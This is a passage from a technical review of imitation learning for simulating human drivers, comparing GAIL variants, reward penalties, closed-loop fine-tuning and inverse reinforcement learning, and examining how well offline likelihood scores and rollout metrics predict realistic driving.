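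The remedy, parameter-sharing GAIL (PS-GAIL), uses one policy for all the controlled cars during training. Each car responds to its own surroundings, and all of them contribute to a single policy update. Training adds ten cars every 200 updates and ends with a phase in which the policy drives 100 cars at once. The gradual increase matters because every change to the policy also changes the traffic it has to handle.

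The researchers trained three models of each kind and averaged the results of 10,000 runs of up to 20 seconds, each with 100 controlled cars. PS-GAIL stayed closer to the recorded trajectories than single-car GAIL, especially later in the runs. It also collided, braked hard and drove off the road less often. Its errors still grew with the number of controlled cars, but much more slowly than those of single-car GAIL.

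These results limit how much benefit can be attributed to a learned reward. GAIL's reward covers states that no human visited, but the simulated cars run only the policy. GAIL trained that policy to maximize the reward among replayed cars, and the policy needed more training once the traffic changed. The experiment included no cloned policies, so it does not show whether they would have deteriorated even faster.

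PS-GAIL also gives every car the same reward and policy. Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge that real drivers differ, for example in how much they value a smooth ride or a large gap between cars. They gave the policy the car's current acceleration and turn rate, which is nearly the same information as the previous action that Kuefler and colleagues had found harmful. Bhattacharyya and colleagues do not discuss whether this caused problems.

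In a later article, Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested whether models can keep to a single driver's style. The drivers were programs on an oval track, set to be aggressive, passive, fast but far behind the car ahead, or slow but close behind it. Each model trained on 960 five-second demonstrations, then took over from one of these drivers and continued for 30 seconds.

Plain GAIL kept to the driver's style for about ten seconds and then drifted toward average driving. A direct model, trained without a simulator, compressed a stretch of the driver's behavior into a short style code and predicted actions from that code. It held an appropriate speed for the full 30 seconds but ran off the road. Burn-InfoGAIL, an adversarial model with a similar style code, had the lowest errors over the longest period. The direct model did better than plain GAIL on speed, so its failure to stay on the road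 did not mean that it had learned less about the drivers.

### Penalties written by hand

PS-GAIL still produced too many collisions and other unwanted events. Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues (2019), in *Simulating Emergent Properties of Human Driving Behavior*, added penalties to PS-GAIL's learned reward, a method they call reward augmented imitation learning (RAIL). A car receives a penalty R for a collision or for leaving the road by at least 10 cm, and half as much for braking at 3 m/s² or harder. If several penalties apply, only the largest counts. In a smoother version, the road-departure penalty starts when the car comes within half a meter of the road's edge, the braking penalty starts at 2 m/s², and both rise steadily from there.

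The researchers tried values of R between 0 and 5,000 and chose 2,000 for the abrupt penalties and 1,000 for the smooth ones. They trained on the first 15 minutes of the Highway 101 recordings and tested on scenes from the other 30, again with 100 controlled cars and 20-second runs. RAIL had fewer collisions, less off-road driving and less hard braking than PS-GAIL, as expected, since it penalized those events. It also came closer to real traffic in the number of lane changes, the time gaps between cars and the distribution of speeds, none of which it penalized. Its errors in position, speed and lane offset were lower than PS-GAIL's throughout the 20 seconds, and lowest with the smooth penalties.

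The penalties improved rollout fidelity, probably because they kept the policy away from useless situations during training, so it spent more time learning about ordinary traffic. This reward was not learned from the recordings.

The penalties could also make a model less humanlike. In their mathematical analysis, Bhattacharyya and colleagues treat a penalty as a ban on certain state-action pairs. The policy can still match human driving exactly if people never produce the banned pairs, but otherwise it loses that part of their behavior. Few drivers leave the road, but many occasionally brake hard, and a simulator for testing automated vehicles needs to include some drivers who brake that way.

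### Training in the simulator without a learned reward

None of the highway experiments so far separates the effect of GAIL's learned reward from the effect of its training in a simulator. Bitzer and colleagues included a method that trains in a simulator without a learned reward.

Bitzer and colleagues used exiD, a collection of 16 hours of drone recordings of entries and exits on German highways, cut into ten-second scenes with two steps per second. The test set had 552 scenes, and no recording contributed scenes to both training and testing. After three recorded steps, the model took over each car, controlling about 26 cars per scene on average. They used the same basic network for every training method and trained each method five times from different random starting points.

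The method without a learned reward works as follows.

1. Start the simulated cars from a recorded scene.
2. Let the policy drive them to the end of the scene, choosing one definite action per car at each step.
3. Measure the squared distances between the simulated and recorded positions, with different weights for errors along and across the road.
4. Use derivatives to trace these errors back to the earlier actions that caused them, and adjust the policy.

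Like MGAIL, this deterministic training needs a differentiable simulator, but it has no classifier. The table gives averages over the five trained models. "Collisions" is the share of cars that collided at least once, and "off-road" is the share of frames in which a car was off the road. Displacement error is the average distance from the recorded path over five seconds. The last column is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between simulated and real accelerations, multiplied by 100.

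| Method | Collisions (%) | Off-road (%) | Displacement error (m) | Acceleration mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM and MOBIL rules | 0.80 | 0.00 | 5.31 | 17.64 |
| Cloning, likelihood loss | 2.67 | 6.42 | 2.22 | 8.02 |
| Cloning, squared-error loss | 3.10 | 4.36 | 4.15 | 12.54 |
| Adversarial plus cloning | 1.70 | 2.95 | 1.95 | 1.82 |
| Deterministic, through the simulator | 0.51 | 0.68 | 1.25 | 1.05 |
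| Adversarial plus deterministic | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.86 |

In these experiments, closed-loop training brought large gains without a learned reward. The most informative comparison is between squared-error cloning and deterministic training. Both learn from squared errors and neither learns a reward. They differ mainly in that deterministic training uses states that its own actions produced, though it also starts from the cloned network, and the cloned version has an extra loss term for the direction of travel. Deterministic training reduced both collisions and off-road driving by 84 percent compared with squared-error cloning. Adding adversarial training to likelihood-based cloning reduced collisions by 36 percent and off-road driving by 54 percent.

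Deterministic training probably works because it teaches the policy to recover from its own mistakes, even if no driver in the recordings made them. If the policy's early actions put the car 20 cm too far right, the loss still compares the car with the recorded path, so the policy learns to steer back. This only makes sense while the simulated car stays fairly close to the real one. Once it is 30 meters behind, copying the recorded driver's lane change may be wrong.

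Adding the classifier to deterministic training still reduced displacement error from 1.25 to 0.93 meters, a clear difference given how little the five runs varied. The changes in collisions and off-road driving are less certain. For example, off-road driving fell by 0.09 percentage points, but its standard deviation across runs was more than 0.3 for both methods.

Deterministic training has an advantage on displacement error because its loss is closely related to that measure. But it also beat the adversarial-plus-cloning policy in the table on collisions, off-road driving and the distributions of speed, acceleration and lane changes, none of which its loss measures directly. Bitzer and colleagues warn that the ranking may depend on how well they tuned the adversarial method. They also suspect that highway traffic offers too few distinct choices to put a policy at a disadvantage for always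 picking the same action in a given state.

Adversarial training was also unstable. With the cloning loss and a policy that used a mixture of bell curves, its displacement error averaged 7.8 meters across the five runs, with a standard deviation of 8.3 meters. Instability is a known difficulty of training a policy and a classifier against each other. A newer form of IRL called inverse soft-Q learning (IQ-Learn) avoids this adversarial setup by learning a single function that represents both the reward and the policy.

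Bitzer and colleagues report no one-step scores. Their deterministic policies produced some of the best rollouts, but would have an infinite loss on a likelihood test because they give almost every recorded action a density of zero. A modeler could get a finite score by adding a bell curve around the chosen action, but the score would depend on the curve's width.

A comparison between two cloned policies may come closer to a real reversal. One policy outputs a single bell curve, and the other outputs a mixture. Because the mixture includes the single curve as a special case, it can fit the training data at least as well. In rollouts, however, the mixture's displacement error was 3.42 meters, compared with 2.22 for the single curve, and its acceleration mismatch was nearly three times as large. Without held-out likelihoods, it is impossible to tell whether the mixture fitted human driving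 better but drove worse, or was just trained badly.

The rule-based controller shows why collisions alone are a poor measure of human likeness. It crashed less than a third as often as the likelihood-trained clone and never left the road. But its paths were on average more than five meters from the recorded ones, and its accelerations were much less like people's.

### Replayed traffic and collision penalties again

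Bitzer and colleagues also repeated their closed-loop training with the policy controlling one car while all the others replayed recorded movements, then tested the policy in control of every car. Off-road driving rose from 0.68 to 1.46 percent for the deterministic method and from 0.59 to 1.59 percent for its combination with adversarial training. The adversarial-plus-cloning policy lost its advantage on collisions, with a rate of 2.65 percent, practically the same as the likelihood-trained clone's 2.67 percent. As the PS-GAIL results also showed, closed-loop training helps most when the training traffic behaves like the test traffic. There were exceptions, including the unstable mixture policy, which did better after training among replayed cars.

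Their results with a collision penalty are harder to reconcile with RAIL's, where penalties improved realism even on measures they did not target. Adding the penalty to the best single-curve method cut collisions from 0.39 to 0.17 percent, but off-road driving rose from 0.59 to 2.28 percent, displacement error from 0.93 to 1.47 meters, and acceleration mismatch from 0.86 to 2.35.

One likely reason is that RAIL also penalized leaving the road, whereas this penalty covered only collisions, so the policy could avoid them by driving off the road. PS-GAIL, RAIL's starting point, also had many faults for a penalty to correct, while the policy here already collided in fewer than one case in 200. Evidently, a penalty can make a poor model drive more like a human but a good one less so.

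### Studies that infer a reward

In *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Wu and Lv (2020) inferred drivers' rewards from 15 minutes of the Highway 101 recordings. They assumed that a driver imagines several paths for the next five seconds, judges the results and picks one.

1. From a recorded starting state, generate about 30 candidate paths. Each combines a final speed within 5 m/s of the current one with a choice to keep or change lanes.
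2. Simulate each path and compute a list of features f, such as speed, acceleration, closeness to the cars ahead and behind, collisions, and braking that the path would force on others.
3. Give each path the reward R = θ·f, where θ is a list of weights, and a probability proportional to e^R.
4. Adjust the weights to make the recorded path as probable as possible.

The method is maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning trained by maximum likelihood. It scores a whole five-second path at a time, so it does not have to run reinforcement learning each time the weights change.

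Huang and colleagues tested the model on 100 drivers. They measured the distance between each driver's actual position after five seconds and the nearest endpoint of the model's three most probable paths. The average error was 2.07 meters with a separate reward for each driver and 2.68 meters with one reward for all drivers. The error was 4.50 meters for the IDM and MOBIL rules and 4.99 meters for the assumption of constant speed.

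The model chose a path only once, from a recorded state, and a controller then followed it, so this was not a closed-loop test. The comparison also favored the reward-based models, which had three attempts while the rule-based and constant-speed models had one. It included no cloned policy, so it does not rank direct models against reward-based ones.

The lead of the personal rewards is also somewhat suspect, because the training and test data overlap. Each driver's trip lasted about 50 to 70 seconds, and Huang and colleagues cut it into 50 five-second pieces, so the pieces must overlap heavily. They randomly chose 35 for training and 15 for testing. A typical test piece therefore shares most of its seconds with a training piece from the same trip. The reward has too few weights to memorize a path, but they can still adapt to the traffic on that trip.

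Huang and colleagues report log-likelihoods only for the training data. With personal rewards, the average was −2.06 per path, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 13 percent, compared with about 3 percent if probability were spread evenly over 30 candidates. When they had the surrounding cars follow their recorded movements instead of braking for the simulated car, the average improved slightly, to −2.02. But the test error rose from 2.07 to 2.15 meters with personal rewards and from 2.68 to 3.17 meters with the shared reward.

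They attribute this to replayed cars, which make some reasonable paths look like crashes. Those paths lose their probability, and the recorded path gains some even though the model of the driver is no better. The result qualifies the claim that likelihood needs no simulator, because for this reward-based model, even the probability of a recorded path depends on how simulated traffic would have responded to the paths the driver didn't take. The result compares training likelihood with test error, so it doesn't show a reversal between held-out tests.

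Good results with one inferred reward do not guarantee that others will transfer. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) replicated a driver model based on inverse reinforcement learning from an earlier automated-vehicle controller and found that it did not generalize to real traffic. The paper checks tactical behavior, such as whether a driver changes lanes, separately from operational behavior, such as how large a safety margin the driver keeps. A single distance after five seconds cannot separate the two, because a model could pick the right lane and still follow too closely.

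Sackmann, Bey and colleagues applied AIRL to drivers in *Modeling Driver Behavior using Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Sackmann later worked with Konstantinidis on the 2025 comparison of AIRL and cloning mentioned earlier, which did use closed-loop rollouts. Its recordings came from another traffic dataset, INTERACTION, so it provides a check outside these highways. The cloned policy collided in 10.61 percent of cases and the AIRL policy in 0.65 percent, but their position errors after ten seconds differed by only 5 percent (14.35 meters for cloning and 13.63 for AIRL).

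The large difference in collisions agrees with Kuefler and colleagues' findings, but here too only the adversarial policy was trained in the simulator. Measuring how much of the improvement came from the reward would require a third policy, trained in the same simulator to follow the recorded paths.

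## Whether offline scores predict closed-loop behavior in other settings

The highway studies compared a handful of policies each, and few of them scored the same policies on recordings as well as in rollouts. Research on city driving offers much larger samples. It asks how closely offline scores, taken on recorded states, track closed-loop performance across dozens of models. The usual measure is the correlation r, which is 1 when one score is an exact straight-line function of the other and 0 when there is no such relation. If both scores follow bell curves, the chance that the offline score correctly ranks two randomly chosen models is

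1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

A correlation of 0.5 therefore gets 67 percent of pairs right, when tossing a coin would get 50.

### Forty-five steering networks

Codevilla and colleagues did one of the first systematic studies of whether offline scores predict driving performance. They trained 45 neural networks to steer from camera images in CARLA, a city-driving simulator. The networks differed in training data, depth, loss function and regularization. The networks controlled only the steering, while the program that had supplied the demonstrations controlled the throttle and brake. They tested each network at 11 points in its training, offline on recorded driving and online on 25 trips, in a town and weather absent from the training data.

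The mean squared steering error had a correlation of only 0.39 with the share of successful trips (in absolute value, since a lower error should mean more success). The mean absolute error, which gives large mistakes less weight, reached 0.61. A coarse measure that checks only whether the network steers left, right or straight reached 0.65. Adding up errors over successive steps did not help, although it was meant to catch steady drift.

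Changing the validation data helped more. Adding noise to the demonstrator's driving raised the correlation for squared error from 0.39 to 0.54, and adding images from two cameras pointing 30 degrees to either side raised it to 0.77. The view from a side camera roughly matches the view from a car pointing off course, so the offline test then includes states that call for a recovery.

Four of the networks differed only in their protection against memorizing the training data. One method, dropout, switches off random parts of the network during training. The table gives each network's squared steering error and success rate.

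| Protection | Error, familiar town | Success | Error, new town | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0014 | 92% | 0.0092 | 8% |
| Mild dropout | 0.0010 | 84% | 0.0074 | 20% |
| Strong dropout | 0.0007 | 76% | 0.0166 | 4% |
| Strong dropout, altered images | 0.0013 | 88% | 0.0051 | 36% |

The ranking of the networks by offline error is the exact reverse of their ranking by success in the familiar town, but the two rankings match in the new town. The reversal may be chance, since success rates of 76 and 92 percent are only four trips apart. Offline error predicted success well in the new town because the networks differed so much there. Their errors differed by a factor of three, and the best network completed nine trips while the worst completed one.

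Even so, networks with similar average errors can drive very differently. Codevilla and colleagues describe two such networks, one that crashed on every trip and another that completed most of them. The first made a large but brief mistake in a turn, which had little effect on its average error.

### Eighty-two models on longer routes

Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, repeated the comparison in CARLA under harder conditions. They tested 82 variants of one imitation model, TransFuser, on 36 routes that averaged 1.5 kilometers. The variants differed in network size, sensors, training length and the amount of dropout applied while driving. The main closed-loop measure was the driving score, which multiplies the share of a route completed by a penalty for collisions and other infractions.

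| Study | Offline measure | Correlation | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codevilla and colleagues | Squared error, front camera | 0.39 | 63% |
| Codevilla and colleagues | Squared error, three cameras | 0.77 | 78% |
| Aich and colleagues | Wrong choice of left, right or straight | 0.22 | 57% |
| Aich and colleagues | Steering off by more than 10 percent | 0.56 | 69% |
| Aich and colleagues | Uncertainty-weighted error | 0.69 | 74% |

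The measures with correlations of 0.22 and 0.56 were among the best in the earlier study by Codevilla and colleagues, where both had reached about 0.65. The drop is larger than it looks because Aich and colleagues kept all 82 of their models, while Codevilla and colleagues discarded the half with the worst offline scores before computing correlations. This narrows the range of quality. If offline and closed-loop scores both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.58 among all models shrinks to 0.39 in the better half.

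Their own measure gives more weight to errors at moments when the network's predictions are uncertain. They run the network several times with random parts switched off, calculate the variance of its predictions, and multiply each error by a power of that variance. The final score is a weighted sum of several such errors. Its correlation is 0.69, compared with 0.61 for the best earlier measure. They optimized the weights in the sum, which would inflate the correlation if they used the same 82 models for tuning and testing.

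The measure worked about as well when the uncertainty came from one fixed model and was applied to all the others, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.73 for two such models. The same moments are evidently difficult for the different networks, so the improvement seems to come from emphasizing those moments.

These models were also variants of a single architecture, some of them weakened by switching off up to 30 percent of the network while it drove. A weakened network probably does worse on both tests, which raises the correlation. The correlation could be lower among well-trained models.

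### What carries over to likelihood

Both studies measured errors, but their results also apply to the simplest likelihood tests. If a policy outputs a bell curve with center μ(s) and a fixed width σ, its one-step loss is

−ln π(a|s) = (a − μ(s))²/(2σ²) + ln(σ√(2π)).

For a bell curve of fixed width, the negative log-likelihood averaged over a recording is the mean squared error multiplied by one constant and added to another. Neither constant affects a correlation, so if Codevilla and colleagues had put the same bell curve around every network's steering angle, the likelihood would have had the same correlation of 0.39 with success. If each network instead had the width that best fits its own errors, the average would be half the logarithm of the mean squared error plus a constant, which would rank the networks in the same order.

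The results are less informative about policies whose width depends on the state. The likelihood then divides each squared error by σ(s)², so it gives less weight to errors where the policy predicts a wide range of actions. Aich and colleagues' measure instead gives more weight to errors where repeated runs of the network disagree. That disagreement reflects how little the network has learned, whereas a wide predicted range may correctly reflect how much people vary. But training can also widen the range because the network predicts badly in sharp turns, and the likelihood would then understate a dangerous weakness.

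Both studies used programs as demonstrators and measured how well the models drove in closed loop. The correlation between likelihood and human likeness could therefore be stronger or weaker than these figures.

### Planners with opposite rankings

The most striking reversal comes from nuPlan, a benchmark built from 1,300 hours of real driving. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) tested programs that plan a car's path. The open-loop score compares a program's eight-second forecast with what the human driver did. The closed-loop score comes from 15-second simulations and rewards progress, comfort and avoiding collisions. Both scores run from 0 to 100. In the closed-loop results below, the other cars follow IDM, the car-following rule also used as a baseline on the highways.

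| Planner | Type | Open-loop | Closed-loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 92 |
| IDM | Rules | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Rules, learned forecast | 84 | 92 |
| Replayed human driver | – | 100 | 80 |

Across the first six planners, the correlation between the scores is −0.92. Adding PDM-Hybrid weakens it to about −0.55. PDM-Hybrid takes the path from PDM-Closed and uses a neural network to adjust only the points more than two seconds ahead. The simulated car's controller uses only the first two seconds of any plan, so the two planners drive identically, but the adjustment doubles the open-loop score from 42 to 84. Much of that score therefore depends on predictions that never influence the car. A one-step test instead scores the action the policy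 is about to take, so we can infer little about one-step likelihood from these correlations. Dauner and colleagues recommend a forecast of about two seconds for judging how humanlike a planner is.

The closed-loop score is also a poor measure of human likeness, since the recorded human scores 80 and a rule-based system scores 92. The human loses some points because the controller sometimes drifts off the recorded path.

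*Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the paper that presents nuPlan, also finds that learned planners score best in open loop but IDM scores best in closed loop. It warns that IDM may have an unfair advantage when the cars around it follow a similar rule. That advantage cannot fully explain the result, because IDM still beat the best learned planner, 76 to 73, when Dauner and colleagues ran the test with replayed traffic.

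### Copying past actions

Giving a model information about the car's past behavior is a common cause of good predictions combined with bad driving, including in some of the same planners. The basic version of PDM-Open receives only the car's current motion. Adding its motion over the previous two seconds raised the open-loop score from 69 to 72 but lowered the closed-loop score from 51 to 38. Kuefler and colleagues left the previous action out of the inputs to their highway policies because of a similar problem.

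De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) analyze this problem in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, using the example of a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that sees the light can learn to brake when it is on, and this rule predicts the driver's braking very well in recordings. But the light is a result of braking, so a network that relies on it has no cue to start braking. A record of the car's recent actions can mislead a network in the same way.

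A small calculation shows how a likelihood test can reward the mistake. Suppose a driver brakes for 2 seconds out of every 20, which is 20 steps out of 200. Policy R repeats the previous pedal with probability 0.99 and ignores the road. It is wrong only when braking starts and when it stops, so its average loss is

(198 × 0.010 + 2 × 4.605)/200 = 0.056 nats.

Policy S chooses a pedal based only on the road. It is right 97 percent of the time, with its mistakes scattered at random, and it assigns each choice a probability of 97 percent. Its loss is 0.135 nats, more than twice R's. In a rollout, however, R starts to brake with a probability of 1 percent per step, whatever is ahead. If a car stops in front of it, R has under a 10 percent chance of braking within the next second, while S almost always brakes at once.

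More held-out recordings would not reveal R's weakness, because they would also contain long stretches of unchanged braking. A modeler could measure loss separately at the moments when the action changes, where R's loss is 4.6 nats. Better information about the road also seems to help. When PDM-Open received the center line of its route, adding past motion no longer changed its closed-loop score in reactive traffic, which was 54 either way.

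### A racing driver's likelihood and path

Subosits and colleagues reported both an actual log-likelihood and a closed-loop measure of human likeness. They used reinforcement learning to train a program to drive a simulated racing car as fast as possible, then tried two ways of making it resemble a professional driver. The first added a term to the training loss that makes the driver's recorded actions more probable. The second added a reward for staying near the driver's average path, with larger penalties for straying where the driver was very consistent. The figures are averages over four training runs.

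| Training | Log-likelihood of driver's actions | Path deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Speed only | −5.88 | 85,804 |
| Speed and likelihood | 4.62 | 86,405 |
| Speed and path reward | −1.09 | 508 |
| Speed, likelihood and path reward | 4.91 | 2,842 |

The likelihood term raised the log-likelihood by 10.5 but left the path as far from the driver's as before. The path reward cut that deviation by more than 99 percent but raised the log-likelihood by less than half as much. The two tests therefore rank the middle two programs in opposite orders, by wide margins. The program with the likelihood term learned what the driver does on the driver's own line around the track, but the reward for speed caused it to drive a different line.

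As expected, each program did best on the measure it had trained for. The likelihood also appears to have been computed on the training laps rather than on held-out ones. A purely cloned policy would have no speed reward drawing it away from the human's path. Still, the result shows that likelihood can improve greatly without changing the rollouts. The last row shows that one policy can do well on both measures.

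### Fine-tuning a traffic model on its own rollouts

Traffic simulation allows a more direct comparison, because researchers can continue training a cloned model in closed loop. Zhang, Karkus and colleagues did this with SMART in *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models*. SMART works much like a language model, selecting each road user's next half-second of movement from a vocabulary of 2,048 short paths, called tokens. The fine-tuning method is called CAT-K, short for "closest among top K".

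1. Start from a recorded scene.
2. For each road user, list the K tokens that the model considers most probable.
3. Carry out whichever of them ends closest to the recorded next position.
4. Find the token in the whole vocabulary that would have ended closest, and train the model to make it more probable in the state it had reached.
5. Repeat from the new state.

The method is ordinary cloning when K equals the whole vocabulary. With K = 1, the model always takes its most likely token, even if that means driving straight where the recorded car turned left. The recording is then useless for correcting it. Zhang and colleagues used K = 32 for their competition entry.

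On a local test with 880 scenes, the cloned model had a realism score of 0.7581. Five more rounds of cloning raised it to 0.7590, and five rounds of CAT-K with K = 32 raised it to 0.7616. Training with K = 1 lowered it to 0.6361. This drop supports Bitzer and colleagues' earlier suspicion that similar deterministic training worked on highways only because highways offer few distinct choices.

In the Waymo challenge, the fine-tuned model scored 0.7702, against 0.7591 for the published model of the same size. But when Zhang and colleagues tuned the cloned model's settings as carefully as their own, it reached 0.7671, so tuning accounted for nearly three-quarters of the apparent gain. They also applied CAT-K to a model that controls a single car, which reduced collisions by 26 percent and off-road driving by 34 percent. In 880 scenes, that meant roughly 37 collisions instead of 50, and three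 off-road cases instead of five.

*Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models* (2024) uses rollouts for all its main comparisons, so they do not show whether the one-step score changed too. The paper lists "likelihoods" for speed, collisions and other quantities, but these are the challenge's histogram scores for simulated traffic. There is little reason to expect a large gain on the one-step test, because CAT-K trains the model in states that its own rollouts reach, while the test scores it in recorded states. If the one-step score stayed the same or fell slightly while realism rose, that would be good evidence that the two measure different things. Checking this would take only one pass over the validation recordings.

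*Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (Kieto, 2026) also lacks paired offline and closed-loop results. Kieto trained a cloned policy on 3.3 hours of driving and measured its offline errors in detail. He reports that it drove for hours on empty roads without a collision, but he logged no closed-loop scores. He released a policy from an early stage of training, and the validation loss had fallen by half by the end. Logged drives from both stages would have shown whether the lower loss came with better driving.

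### Fitting a car-following rule

The same problem is easier to analyze in simple models with a few parameters. Traffic engineers can fit a rule such as the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) to a recorded driver in two ways. In a step-by-step fit, they choose the parameters that best predict the driver's acceleration from each recorded state. In a trajectory fit, they simulate the driver's car behind the recorded car ahead and choose the parameters that best reproduce the recorded gap between the two cars. *Microscopic Calibration and Validation of Car-Following Models* (Treiber and Kesting, 2013) compares the two methods.

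The step-by-step fit maximizes likelihood if the driver's deviations from the rule are independent from one step to the next. But real deviations last longer than one step. A driver who looks away for two seconds makes about the same error 20 times in a row, and such autocorrelated errors can badly distort the fit.

Consider a simplified driver behind a leader at constant speed. Let y be the difference between the current gap and the one the driver wants. At every tenth of a second, the driver removes a fraction k of it but also makes an error e:

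y_{t+1} = y_t − k y_t + e_t, with e_t = φ e_{t−1} + u_t.

Here u is fresh random noise, and φ is the share of each error that carries over to the next step. A step-by-step fit that ignores the carry-over will, with enough data, estimate the correction as

k̂ = k(1 − φ) / [1 + (1 − k)φ].

With no carry-over, the estimate of k is right. With k = 0.02 and φ = 0.95, the estimate is 0.0005, about a fortieth of the true value. When the gap is too large, a lasting error is usually still widening it, which hides the driver's correction. The real driver's correction would halve a deviation in 3.4 seconds, but the fitted model's would take more than two minutes, so a simulated car that falls behind stays behind much longer than a real one would.

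A trajectory fit avoids this problem because the simulated gap depends only on the leader's recorded movement and the model's parameters, so the driver's past errors cannot affect it. The fit does require that the leader's speed vary enough to show how the follower responds, and that the follower's errors be unrelated to those variations. Punzo and Montanino (2016), in *Speed or Spacing?*, argue for fitting cumulative quantities such as distance traveled rather than speed or acceleration, because these preserve information about when the errors occurred.

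Fitting by likelihood can also solve the problem if the modeler includes the carry-over. The model then predicts each step from the previous error as well as the current gap, and the fit recovers the correct k. In this example, its log-likelihood is 1.0 nat per step higher than that of the distorted fit, so a one-step comparison would clearly favor it. Like Policy R, this model uses the recent past, but it also contains a rule for correcting the gap, which continues to work when the model generates its own errors in a rollout.

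### Simulated participants

Psychologists who model choices usually compare their models by likelihood. *The Importance of Falsification in Computational Cognitive Modeling* (Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin, 2017) argues that they should also simulate each model and check whether it produces the behavior they want to explain. A likelihood comparison picks the best of the available models, but all of them may be wrong. Simulation can show that the winning model is wrong because it fails to produce the main effect in the data, even if its likelihood is much higher than the others'.

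A typical experiment asks people to choose repeatedly between two options, one of which pays off more often. Halfway through, the better option becomes the worse one. The standard learning model keeps an estimate Q of each option's value and updates it after every reward r:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q),

where α sets the speed of learning. The option with the higher estimate is more likely to be the next choice.

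Suppose a participant repeats the previous choice on 90 percent of trials. A model that repeats the last choice with probability 0.9 has a loss of 0.325 nats per trial. A learning model that assigns probability 0.85 to its predicted choice, and is right 85 percent of the time, has a loss of 0.423. The repeating model leads by about 10 nats over 100 trials, although it doesn't learn. On the recorded data, it mostly repeats the participant's choices, which are usually good because the participant has learned. When it generates its own choices, it picks the better option only half the time and does not respond to the reversal.

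Simulation alone would not be enough either, because many learning models produce a rise in good choices and a dip after the reversal. Likelihood can separate these models by their trial-by-trial predictions. A model that combines learning with a tendency to repeat may well do best on both tests. As with the car-following rule, the likelihood ranking was misleading mainly because the candidate models lacked an important part of the behavior.

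### When the two scores rise together

The best evidence that the two tests agree comes from scaling up models. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), from a team at Waymo, reports that closed-loop results improve along with open-loop ones as models and training budgets grow. The leaderboard in Zhang and colleagues' study offers weak support for this. Of two versions of SMART trained by cloning, the one with 102 million parameters scored 0.7614 for realism and the one with 7 million scored 0.7591.

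This is compatible with the reversals, because a correlation depends on which models are in the sample. Suppose closed-loop performance is the sum of a part that the offline score captures and an unrelated part. If the first part varies across models with a standard deviation of σ_x and the second with σ_z, the correlation is

r = σ_x / √(σ_x² + σ_z²).

r is 0.89 when the captured part varies twice as much as the rest, and 0.45 when it varies half as much. Models that share an architecture, inputs and training objective, and differ mainly in size or training time, probably resemble the first case. The walking-robot experiments fit this pattern, since validation loss tracked reward over a whole training run but not among the late policies.

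The correlation can be negative when a design choice improves one score and worsens the other, as adding past motion did for PDM-Open. A high correlation among cloned models of different sizes therefore does not guarantee that likelihood will correctly rank cloned policies against adversarial ones, which differ in much more than size. Validation data that included states away from the demonstrator's path would make the offline score more useful for this comparison, but for human drivers, someone would first have to record how people recover from such states.

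## Whether closed-loop scores can be trusted

The city-driving studies treated closed-loop performance as the standard that offline scores should predict. For models of human behavior, that standard also needs checking, because a rollout score compares simulated behavior with a recording on a chosen measure, and each common measure has faults that let an unrealistic model score well.

### A lane change with even odds

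The simplest measure is the distance between the simulated car and the recorded one. Suppose that in some situation half of all drivers change lanes and half stay, and that the lanes are 3.6 meters apart. A model that always drives along the line between the lanes is always 1.8 meters from the recorded driver, so its mean squared error is 1.8² = 3.24. A perfect model picks each lane half the time, as drivers do. It matches the recorded driver half the time and is 3.6 meters off otherwise, so its mean squared error is ½ × 3.6² = 6.48. This is twice the error of the first model, even though no driver drives between the lanes.

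Without the squaring, the two models have the same average error, 1.8 meters. But average distance gives a better score to a model that always makes the most common choice. If 60 percent of drivers stay, a model that always stays has an average error of 1.44 meters, while the true model has 1.73.

The usual remedy is to run the model several times and score only the run closest to the recording. With 32 runs, the true model almost certainly has at least one in the recorded lane, while the model between the lanes is still 1.8 meters off. But this measure ignores the other 31 runs, so a model can score well even if it leaves the road in three-quarters of its runs. If it split the rest evenly between the two lanes, it would miss the recorded lane in all 32 runs only 1.4 percent of the time, and its average error at the end of the maneuver would be about 5 centimeters.

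Both faults appear in the 2023 Waymo challenge results that Montali and colleagues report. Distances are in meters, and the last column is the challenge's own score.

| Model | Average distance | Best of 32 | Challenge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wayformer, one future repeated | 2.50 | 2.50 | 0.575 |
| MTR+++ | 2.13 | 1.68 | 0.608 |
| MVTE (winner) | 3.86 | 1.67 | 0.645 |
| Joint-MultiPath++ | 5.29 | 2.05 | 0.533 |

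Wayformer, which repeated its most probable future 32 times, had a much smaller average distance than the winner. Joint-MultiPath++ beat Wayformer on the best of 32, although it did much worse on the challenge's measures of collisions and road departures.

In a scene with many cars, the score also depends on whether the best run is chosen for each car or for the whole scene. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes a joint version that judges all cars together, so that a model cannot combine the best parts of incompatible futures. This test is hard even for a perfect model. If ten cars each choose independently between two lanes with even odds, the best of 32 runs still puts about two of them in the wrong lane.

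Variety can also be measured without the recording. In *Flow-ERD*, Hwang (2026) notes that the challenge compares 32 simulated futures with a single recorded one, and adds a score based on the distance between pairs of simulated futures. Erratic driving would also raise this score, so it has to be used alongside a measure of realism.

### Matching distributions one at a time

A comparison of distributions allows the simulated car to choose differently from the recorded driver. Researchers usually compare one quantity at a time, such as speed, acceleration or time to collision (the time until a car would hit the one ahead if both kept their speed). This ignores how the quantities are related.

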